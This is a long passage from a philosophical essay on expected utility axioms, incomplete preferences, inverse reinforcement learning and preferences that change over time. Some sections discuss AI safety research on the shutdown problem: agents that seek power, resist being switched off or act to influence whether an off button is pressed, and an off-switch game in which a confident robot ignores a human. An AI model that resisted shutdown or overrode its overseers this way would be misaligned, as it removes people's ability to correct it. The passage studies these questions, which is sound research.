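These arguments matter to AI safety researchers because many of them have used a similar one to predict how advanced systems will behave. They say that a sufficiently advanced system won't follow a dominated strategy, which is one that leaves it worse off in some respect and better off in none. They also say that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow such strategies. They conclude that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, and often add that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

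Thornley checked the theorems these writers cite and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy the four axioms, which isn't a claim about losses. Savage's theorem is similar, but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that the policies which maximise expected utility are the ones that no other policy dominates, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

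Thornley is right about the theorems, but his conclusion doesn't refute the money-pump arguments, which he accepts are a separate matter. Those arguments rest on assumptions about rational choice that a person could reject. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does. This is true of the arguments for the full-strength axioms, but Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, and Thornley's own policy relies on transitivity.

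In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen formalizes the idea behind the policy as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that its present preferences allow, drops any that were already worse than another plan at an earlier stage, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about future events. Its preferences don't have to be complete or fully transitive, but they can't contain a circle like the professor's.

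A reader commenting on Petersen's article objected that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves exactly as if it had a complete ranking that favoured that plan. Petersen replied with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could just as well have set off towards the other.

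Whether this answer is good enough depends on why we want to know. Petersen is right if we want to find out what someone values. The woman who keeps the album after giving up the egg has not come to prefer it, so an adviser who recorded a preference would be mistaken. But the reader has a point if we want to know whether a machine will let people switch it off, because that depends on what the machine does after choosing its plan.

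The rule can also restrict an agent who meets unforeseen options. Suppose the woman trades the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers her the egg back for a dollar. The rule requires her to refuse, although she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. But Petersen shows that if the agent can rank options within groups but not across them, the agent can always still pick at least one option from each group. So however many offers the woman gets, she will still have some choice between an egg and an album.

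John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences would do better to complete them. They imagine that they are sharing a pizza, and that people offer them swaps that either of them can veto. They give three of the toppings these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up some of these vetoes. If, over many meals, the agreement turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, they eat as much anchovy as before, with ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni, and each gains 10 units of utility. Wentworth and Lorell would use random numbers to keep the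 two kinds of swap in balance, and they infer that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to bind itself in the same way until it has a single utility function.

The loss in this example comes largely from the veto rule. The pair could instead accept swaps between toppings they can't jointly rank, but never take one that is worse for both than a topping they gave up. They could then go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without completing their ranking. Wentworth and Lorell say their argument is informal. It also assumes that David and John expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when making the agreement but not when trading.

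### Caring about the worst outcome

Lara Buchak defends people who break the independence axiom in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Expected utility theory lets people decide how much they value each prize, but requires them to weight the prizes by their probabilities. Buchak thinks people may also decide how much weight to give to the worse outcomes, since they will get only one outcome, not the average. In her theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst prize plus the possible improvements on it, with each improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well.

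Her theory can make sense of the choices that Savage gave up. Take someone who weights a chance p by p², and for whom nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 0.6 and $2.5 million a utility of 1. Her values are:

- $500,000 for certain: 0.6
- a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing: 0.99² × 0.6 + 0.10² × 0.4 ≈ 0.592
- a 10% chance of $2.5 million: 0.10² × 1 = 0.01
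- an 11% chance of $500,000: 0.11² × 0.6 ≈ 0.007

She prefers the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, as Savage did at first.

But Gustafsson has a money pump for people like her. Suppose she is due to receive $500,000, with an 11% chance that a dealer will first offer to swap it for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. She would accept the offer because she values that gamble at about 0.83. So before she knows whether the dealer will come, she in effect holds the gamble worth 0.592. She prefers a certain $500,000 to that gamble, so she would pay a small fee to keep him away, even though she could keep the full $500,000 by refusing the swap.

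She could decide in advance to turn the dealer down and stick to that. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to choose the option she likes less at the time. The woman with the egg never had to do that, so gaps in a ranking are easier to defend than Buchak's attitude to risk. Still, the fee may not show a fault in her. People often pay to limit their future choices, and she may, on reflection, endorse her preference for avoiding the worst outcome.

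### Incomplete preferences in artificial agents

Designers can choose what kind of preferences to aim for in an artificial agent, so they have to ask whether gaps would be useful as well as rational. Petersen wrote his article because Thornley had proposed using gaps to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that does its work well, shuts down when someone presses a button, and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. Thornley had proved that an agent that prefers the button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. He hoped that an agent with a gap between the two outcomes would not try to bring about either.

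In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that AI systems need to allow for gaps in people's preferences. They study a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from her choices. They prove that the robot always stays under the person's supervision if she is fully rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot stays under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

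Gaps in a person's ranking matter because the people who compare answers to train a language model usually have no way to say that they can't rank two answers. Someone forced to choose anyway may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a robot, even though she has made no mistake. A robot that is too sure of what she wants would have less reason to defer to her. Wang (2026) similarly objects to economists who describe incomplete preferences as "bounded rationality".

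This is a good argument for recording the gaps in people's preferences, but it doesn't show that the robot needs gaps in its own preferences about being shut down. For that problem, Benavoli and colleagues instead propose giving absolute priority to the instruction to shut down, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for evading it. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity suggests a drawback to giving one thing absolute priority. An agent that does so will give up a fixed amount of something else for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chance of getting that thing. If everything the robot did carried some tiny risk of interfering with a shutdown, it might give up all its useful work to make that risk slightly smaller. Designers could tell it to ignore very small risks, but they would then have to choose a threshold.

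### If consistency is required, and if it is optional

Suppose first that Gustafsson is right and rationality requires all four axioms. People who want to repair inconsistent values would have a reason to do so, but the axioms would not tell them how. Take the person in Thoma's example whose preferences among three flats form a circle. Reversing any one of the three preferences removes it:

| Preference reversed | Resulting order, best first |
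|---|---|
| Medium over small | Small, large, medium |
| Large over medium | Medium, small, large |
| Small over large | Large, medium, small |

Any of the three flats can end up ranked first. A requirement to fill gaps in a ranking would settle even less, since the woman could satisfy it by ranking the egg first, the album first, or the two equal.

If completeness is optional, as the case for Thornley's policy suggests, the woman has made no mistake, and an adviser would need some other reason to impose a complete ranking on her. This result only partly supports the view that values should stay plural. It shows that gaps in a ranking are permissible, but not that people have many of them, and it doesn't justify preferences that form a cycle.

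In the dispute about completeness, Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether people choosing between options they can't rank may take into account an option they have already turned down. More examples of money pumps probably won't settle this, because the two can agree on what would happen in each. To show that people may not do this, Gustafsson would need to explain why it is wrong even when it leaves them no worse off by their own standards.

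Researchers could more easily test whether gaps in people's rankings harm them. They could find options that people can't rank, announce a series of offers in advance, and see how often people end up with something worse than an option they turned down. They could ask a second group to rank all the options first, then check whether that group did better and whether its members still accepted their rankings a month later. Researchers could also train artificial agents to have gaps and see whether the gaps last through long series of unforeseen offers, including offers to replace the agents' preferences with complete ones.

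## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes?

Even someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom may fail to act on them. Harsanyi's addict keeps taking a drug although, on reflection, he would rather stop. An observer who knew only his behaviour might think either that he wants the drug or that he keeps making a mistake. A preference utilitarian has to decide which is true, because giving him more of the drug helps him only if he really wants it. There is a mathematical argument that no amount of watching him is enough to find out.

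### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, and an agent learns by trial and error to score highly on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) developed early methods for this, which assume that the behaviour is optimal. They hoped to use these methods to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system is maximising.

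Economists have a similar method for inferring what people want from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips. For example, if travellers often take a longer road to avoid a hill, one can estimate how much extra distance they will accept to do so. Recommendations based on such estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

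Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one of them is zero everywhere. Under that function, every action earns the same reward, so anything a person does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent with no goals can behave in any way, including like an agent with goals. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore mistake some agents with goals for indifferent ones.

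A less extreme example is a woman who walks to work through a park. One reward function gives her nothing for being in the park. Another gives her 5 points when she enters and takes away 5 when she walks out of the far gate. If we ignore discounting, every trip has the same total under both functions, so they predict the same route. But if a tram starts running from the middle of the park to her office, the second function gives her a reason to take it, because she would keep the 5 points.

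Observing an agent in new environments can therefore help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer who sees an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards, apart from an added constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Economists often get a single answer in another way, by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each situation. If they are wrong about that reward, their other estimates will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

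### Allowing for noise

People don't always choose what they like best, so most researchers now use a model of noisy choice. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose coffee has a utility of 1 for someone and tea has a utility of 0. If β is 1, she chooses coffee with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or 73%. If β is 3, the probability is 20.1/(20.1 + 1), or 95%. At a β of zero she chooses at random. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons of answers commonly use the same formula.

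Suppose an observer knows only that she chooses coffee 73% of the time. This fits both a utility difference of 1 with a β of 1 and a difference of 1/3 with a β of 3, since only the product of the difference and β affects her choices. This may not matter much for one person, because *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that getting β wrong only rescales the inferred rewards, which leaves their order the same. But it matters for a theory that adds up different people's utilities, because a careless person with strong preferences can look just like a careful person with weak ones.

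Economists and machine learning researchers interpret the noise in people's choices differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' model, a person always chooses what she most wants, but her wants vary in ways the observer can't see. If she has tea on 27% of days, she prefers tea on those days. Machine learning researchers more often treat the tea as a departure from the best choice. The two models give exactly the same probabilities, so an observer can't tell from her choices whether the tea was a mistake.

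The formula works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If the addict takes the drug on nine days out of ten and β is 1, an observer using the formula will conclude that taking it has 2.2 more utility for him than not taking it. More data will only make the observer more confident. The conclusion also depends on assuming that β is positive. An observer who assumed a β of −1 would conclude from the same record that not taking the drug has 2.2 more utility for him, and that he usually chooses the option he values less.

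### Goals and planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this ambiguity into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees her behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

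Consider Priya, who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To stay dry and carry little | She does whatever best achieves this |
| To get wet and carry a lot | She does whatever worst achieves this |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits about umbrellas |
| To do exactly what she in fact does | She does whatever is most rewarding at the time |

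Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour. The proof is short, because one can always suppose that the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Unlike in the case of the woman in the park, we can't solve the problem by watching Priya in new situations, because each explanation would still fit even if we knew what she would do in every possible situation.

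This could lead a machine that tried to give her what she wants to serve her badly. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the machine assumes nothing about her rationality, there is always some reward function she might have for which it would fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Asking Priya what she wants does not avoid the problem, because answering is itself an action. If she always acted against her own goals, she would also tell us the opposite of what she wanted. Her answers count as evidence only if we assume that she usually tries to tell the truth.

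### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Priya's backwards explanation certainly seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not reliably pick out the sensible explanation. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

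1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little extra code. Any explanation of Priya's behaviour therefore contains nearly everything needed to produce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The explanation that she wants nothing consists of a description of her behaviour and a reward of zero. It is therefore close to the shortest possible.
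3. Any sensible explanation has an opposite, which reverses both the reward and the planner. Reversing them takes very little code, so the two are about equally complex.

They also think the sensible explanation of a real person would be much longer than the one without goals, because it would have to include how each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to give the size of the effect for each product and person.

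Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour and environment perfectly, which strengthens the result because real observers know less. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol, and there is no agreed way to rule out such languages. They offer arguments, but no proof, that the sensible explanation is much longer. If they are wrong, the explanation without goals and the reversed one are still about as simple as the sensible one, so an observer relying on simplicity would have no basis for choosing among the three, rather than being led to a wrong one.

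Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. If we count how long the program takes to run, the explanation without goals is still among the simplest. Requiring the reward function and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude that explanation, but it would still allow one in which Priya has fixed habits in some situations and in others wants to do exactly what she does.

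The result is compatible with people having preferences that others can know. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. On this view, an economist who purifies Joe's preferences and a friend who sees that the addict wants to stop both rely on such assumptions. The disagreement is over which assumptions to use and how much they can settle.

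### Assuming something about the mistakes

One approach is to assume a particular bias. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods for inferring people's preferences along with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, which makes rewards seem much more valuable when they are very close in time. Suppose a woman buys a cake whenever she passes a bakery, but often takes a longer way home to avoid passing it. Eating the cake gives her 4 units of pleasure, but an hour later she feels ill, which gives her 6 units of discomfort. When she decides what to do, she divides each amount by one plus the number of hours until she will feel it.

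- At the bakery, the cake is worth 4 − 6/2 = 1, so she buys it.
- Three hours earlier, it is worth 4/4 − 6/5 = −0.2, so she plans to avoid it.

Without the discounting, the cake would be worth 4 − 6 = −2. If we assume that she discounts in this way, we can therefore infer from her detours and purchases together that she would be better off without the cake. But the same record would also fit a woman who likes long walks and cake. Even if we are sure that she discounts hyperbolically, we still have to decide that the discounting is an error. Bernheim and Rangel found the same difficulty with choices that people make in advance and reverse later.

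Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that any list of known biases will leave some out. Researchers could instead learn how people make mistakes from cases where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, without specifying how the rewards led to the behaviour. The system did almost as well as possible on an existing test of inference from imperfect behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor.

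This answers Armstrong and Mindermann's problem where the rewards are known, because a reversed explanation would get the training examples wrong. It works only if the new behaviour is of the same kind as in the training examples. An experimenter can tell people to move a block to a target and then see what mistakes they make. But nobody can assign someone the goals behind her choice of career or husband, and she may make different kinds of mistakes there than she does with blocks.

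Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make fairly good use of limited time and computing power. Someone who acts out of habit may be avoiding the effort of planning, and someone who puts too much weight on extreme events may be judging from a few examples that came to mind. Under this assumption, the choices people make after long thought count as better evidence of what they want. The assumption also makes the backwards explanation of Priya implausible, since it would be strange for her to use her limited time and computing power to frustrate her own goals.

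Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that this approach may avoid the problem. It would do so by assuming that people try to do well by their own standards, not by getting more out of the data. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. It is a good assumption, but it leaves many details open. For example, it doesn't settle whether Joe takes whatever food is at the front of the counter to save himself the effort of deciding or because he doesn't mind which he gets. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can carry out such an analysis in practice, and argue that it also treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker, because one can assume that people use their minds efficiently without assuming that they want as many descendants as possible.

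### Regret, speech and shared psychology

The addict can also tell us that he wants to stop, and he may regret each time he gives in. If we assume that people usually say what they think and regret acting against their own goals, this is strong evidence that taking the drug is a mistake. We can be fairly confident of this if he never regrets refusing the drug, but if he regrets either choice, we learn little about his preferences from his regret.

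We can also draw on what people have in common. If nearly everyone hates being ill, we can reasonably assume that the woman with the cake does too. People probably share enough psychology to agree that Priya wants to stay dry, but perhaps not enough to agree on when ambition is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and others in which the order of the questions changed people's judgements of their own values.

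How someone reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

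If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code to see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because the code gives us information beyond her behaviour. But we would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that estimate, and human brains have no such labels. Armstrong's later attempt to find preferences in people's mental models depends on solving this problem.

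### When the model of the chooser is wrong

If we can't avoid assumptions, we need to know how much harm a wrong one does. In 2022 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that if the assumed model of the chooser is wrong, the inferred reward function is almost always wrong too. Even if we only want to work out what would be best for someone to do, the noisy-choice formula is reliable only if she does the best thing more often than anything else, according to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary. Someone who usually gives in to temptation doesn't meet this condition.

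When actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, even an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues cite this result from work by Joey Hong and colleagues. It describes a worst case, and the result about β suggests that many errors are much less serious.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates an observer who infers the values of several options from the choices of an agent that is still learning about them. When the observer misjudged how uncertain the agent was at the start, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank with more observations. But when the observer used the wrong formula to turn choice probabilities into values, the inferred values were wrong even when it had the exact probabilities. So more data may correct a mistake about what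 someone believed at first without correcting a mistake about how she chooses.

An observer who uses the wrong model may not realize it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that even then the inferred reward is well defined, although it need not be the agent's own. Accurate predictions aren't enough to show that the model is right. Abels and colleagues predicted language models' choices better when they allowed for errors than when they assumed perfect planning. This is a good reason to model errors, but reversing both the preferences and the planner would give exactly the same predictions.

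An apparent mistake or odd preference may also be a response to something the observer can't see. A doctor might withhold a drug because of a symptom nobody recorded, and someone with only the records might infer that she cares little about the patient's recovery. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much such information could be missing, and tried it on simulations and intensive-care records. An observer can use their method to judge when to be cautious, but not to find out what the doctor saw.

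### A machine that stays uncertain

Stuart Russell, who worked with Ng on inverse reinforcement learning, proposed a way to build machines that can work despite these difficulties. His three principles, as Benavoli and colleagues restate them, are that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, that it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell hoped that such a machine would let people correct it, because it would treat their attempts to stop it as evidence that it was doing something they didn't want.

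Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others studied this idea in the original version of the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse. A robot with a plan can carry it out, do nothing or defer to a person, who then lets the robot continue or switches it off. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table gives the expected value of acting at once and of deferring, depending on how often she makes the wrong decision.

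| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer: never wrong | Defer: wrong 30% of the time | Defer: wrong half the time | Defer: always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 | −1 |

If the robot is only 60% sure, it does better by deferring to someone who is wrong 30% of the time, but if it is 90% sure, it does better by ignoring her. This is why Russell wanted the machine to stay uncertain. But the table also shows that deferring is worthwhile only if the person is right often enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the robot can't learn whether she is from her behaviour alone.

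Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to two explanations of Priya's umbrella: that she wants to stay dry and acts on it, and that she wants to get wet and acts against it. Both predict that she will carry the umbrella every rainy morning, so after a thousand rainy mornings the robot will still give them equal probability. It will also have no reason to think that she would switch it off only when she should. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in terms of probability. To calculate how likely her behaviour is, given what she wants, the robot has to average over the possible planners, which requires first assigning each planner a probability.

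So Russell's third principle is incomplete, because behaviour is evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about how people act. This gap does not refute his proposal, since the robot's designers could give very low probability to the idea that people systematically work against their own goals. Benavoli and colleagues regard that idea as unrealistic, and criticise another version of the game that treats an irrational person as one who minimises her own utility. They are surely right, but we know this from our general understanding of people, and the robot would need to be given that understanding.

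Even with that assumption, uncertainty is useful. A robot that considers several models of human error is less likely to act confidently on a bad one, as long as one of them is reasonably accurate. The robot would also need some protection against influencing the behaviour it learns from, since people's later choices might otherwise reflect what it had done to them.

### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that preferences can't be separated from mistakes without assumptions, however much behavioural data is collected. Researchers can still find out whether a few widely shared assumptions would be enough.

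Researchers could begin by testing models of human error on tasks where the goals are known. They could pay people to achieve different goals, make some work under time pressure or with misleading information, and have analysts infer the goals without knowing what each person was paid to do. This would show which models work best, and whether a model that works for one kind of task also works for another.

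Researchers have no independent record of people's goals to check their inferences against. But several teams could analyse the same people's choices, with one team assuming known biases, another assuming limited computation and a third relying mainly on people's statements and regrets. If the teams mostly made the same recommendations, a preference utilitarian's choice among these assumptions would matter little. The researchers could then ask the people whether they agreed that the choices the teams called mistakes were mistakes, varying the order and wording of the questions to see whether the answers were stable.

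The teams would probably agree about customers who overpay for energy and about most addicts who ask for help, but they would be less likely to agree about Joe's cake or Peter's choice between mathematics and history. If they disagreed and the person had no stable view of his own, calling one of his choices a mistake would mean choosing a standard for him.

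## Which preferences count when they change?

Even if an observer could separate people's preferences from their mistakes, the preferences would still change over time. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but has lost all interest in roller coasters by then. If a preference utilitarian counts everything a person ever wants, the boy's wish is a reason to put a reluctant man on the ride. If the theory excludes some wishes because they are old, it needs a rule for which ones. Brandt found no satisfactory rule and came to think that desire satisfaction over a lifetime is not a coherent quantity that anyone could maximise.

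The boy and the man may each have complete and transitive preferences. But a utility function describes what someone prefers at one time, so each has his own, and the two functions rank the options differently.

### One birthday under four rules

Call the boy Leo, and suppose we can measure the strength of his wishes at different ages on one scale. At seventy, he slightly wishes he had gone on the ride, because it would have made a good story.

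| Leo's age when he has the wish | Roller coaster at fifty | Quiet dinner at fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 7 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 |

Harsanyi answered Brandt by counting only present preferences. On this view, Leo is well off to the extent that his current life and the future he can reasonably expect satisfy the informed preferences he has now.

In a passage quoted in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (Sarch, 2013), Hare discussed a different restriction, which counts only what a person wants at a given time for that same time. The happiest person is then the one who most has, at all times, what he prefers to have at those times.

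In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker counts preferences from every time of life, although he was asking how a prudent person acts rather than how much wellbeing a life contains. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves like the members of a group and takes a weighted average of their utilities.

| What counts | Roller coaster | Quiet dinner |
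|---|---|---|
| Present preferences, when Leo is 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Present preferences, when Leo is 50 | 0 | 7 |
| Only preferences about the time at which he has them | 0 | 7 |
| All preferences, added up | 13 | 8 |
| Average with weights of 10%, 60% and 30% | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Average with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Under Harsanyi's rule, Leo's parents have a reason to buy a non-refundable ticket when he is six, and he has a reason to throw it away when he is fifty. The rule can also ignore preferences that a person will have later. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, imagines someone who will prefer pushpin, a simple game, for one more day and then poetry for the rest of his life. If he has to choose one permanently now, his present preference favours pushpin.

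Harsanyi could reply that a sensible person already wants to get what he will want later. Hare thought that prudence required such a preference. But Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, so he lacks this preference for Tuesdays. If we criticise him for that, we are treating his future preferences as important whether or not he cares about them now.

Adding up all of Leo's preferences also raises the question of how the length of time someone has a preference should affect its weight, which Bostrom examines in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*. The table gives each of Leo's ages one entry. If we instead multiplied strength by years, even a wish of strength 1 that lasted from age six to forty-nine would score 43, far more than a wish of strength 7 that lasted a week.

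Pettigrew's average can reproduce several of the other answers, depending on the weights. He does not think only one set of weights is rational, so two reasonable people could use his method and disagree about Leo's birthday.

### Wishes a person has given up

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined that he had wanted for many years to be a poet but no longer did. If past desires counted as much as present ones, he would still have a strong reason to write poems, which is hard to believe.

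Many desires are what Parfit called conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to go swimming this evening, for example, usually wants to swim only if he still feels like it by then. Bykvist (2007) points out in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that ideals are different. A person who wants to be honest wants to be honest in future even if he stops caring about honesty.

Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly against selling but now mildly favours it. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister for the sake of a wish she no longer has. Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a world in which everyone has died but the things they had wanted to exist at that time do. If their wishes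 were strong enough, we would have to choose this empty world over one whose inhabitants were getting what they wanted.

Ignoring past preferences completely also has a drawback. Brandt described a man who rebelled against his religious upbringing and for most of his life did not want a priest at his deathbed. As he was dying, he weakened and asked for one. Hare's restriction supports calling the priest, and so does Heathwood's similar rule that a person benefits only from getting something while he wants it. Sarch argues that anyone who measures wellbeing by actual desires should also count desires about the past and the future, and he defends what this implies in cases like the dying man's.

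Sarch uses an example of Bricker's in support. A man achieves every goal he set himself in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust and thinks he wasted those years. If only preferences about the present count, his wish to have lived differently has no effect on how well his life went. Sarch thinks his life should count as worse because of that wish.

Such questions come up in the care of people with dementia. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether carers should consider values that a patient has lost, given that we don't ordinarily consult people's old values to find out what is good for them.

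In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) helps explain why intuitions differ from case to case. She uses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who lives adventurously when young and quietly when old.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| View when young | +10 | −5 |
| View when old | −3 | +7 |

The life scores 17 if we count only what each self thinks of its own period, and 9 if we count what each self thinks of every period. Bykvist defended the first method for judging how well off a person is at a particular time. He used a second life, in which a young man rates his youth −2 and his old age −4, and later rates them +2 and +4. Adding the two ratings of each period gives zero for both periods, but his life has surely improved, since he disliked it when he was young and likes it now.

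Moreno replies that we can ask two different questions. The first is how good each period is for the person, given everything he ever thinks of it, and the answer is zero for both periods. The second is how well off he is during each period, given everything he cares about at that time. The answer is −6 for the first period and +6 for the second, so in this sense his life has improved.

She also suggests that we sometimes mistake what a wish is about. A young man who loves grapes may say he wants grapes in old age when he is really imagining how much he would enjoy them now, and doesn't care whether his older self gets any. Leo's wish is probably of this kind, because a six-year-old thinking about his fiftieth birthday is likely to picture himself at six on a roller coaster. If so, we can learn little from his case about wishes that people do mean for their later lives. The dying man's old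 wish was about his deathbed, and he may have meant it to hold even if he weakened. That is a reason to give it some weight, but it doesn't settle whether the old wish outweighs what he is asking for now.

### Choices that change the chooser

Leo's preferences change whatever he does. In other cases, a person's choice determines what she will later prefer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she has her first child, and that becoming a parent may also change what she cares about. Paul concluded that she can't choose by comparing how much she would value each life, and suggested that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Pettigrew thinks she can assign probabilities to her future utilities, as she would to any other unknown quantity.

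Bykvist shows that a problem remains even for someone who knows exactly how she would feel. In one example, a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In another, a woman considering marriage will come to prefer whichever life she doesn't choose. In a third, a person's preference between two lives never changes.

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
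|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, so life 1 seems better for her. But she would be indifferent to life 1 if she led it, and glad of life 2 if she led that one. So life 2 seems good for her and life 1 doesn't, which means life 1 can't be better.

To avoid the contradiction, Bykvist gives up the principle that her preference between the lives determines which is better for her. He would judge each life by how she feels about it while she is living it, which favours life 2. This is plausible, but it abandons the core of preferencism as Broome defined it. It also requires a natural zero point between liking a life and disliking it. The utilities that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk built from preferences among gambles have no such point, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the preferences they represent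 unchanged.

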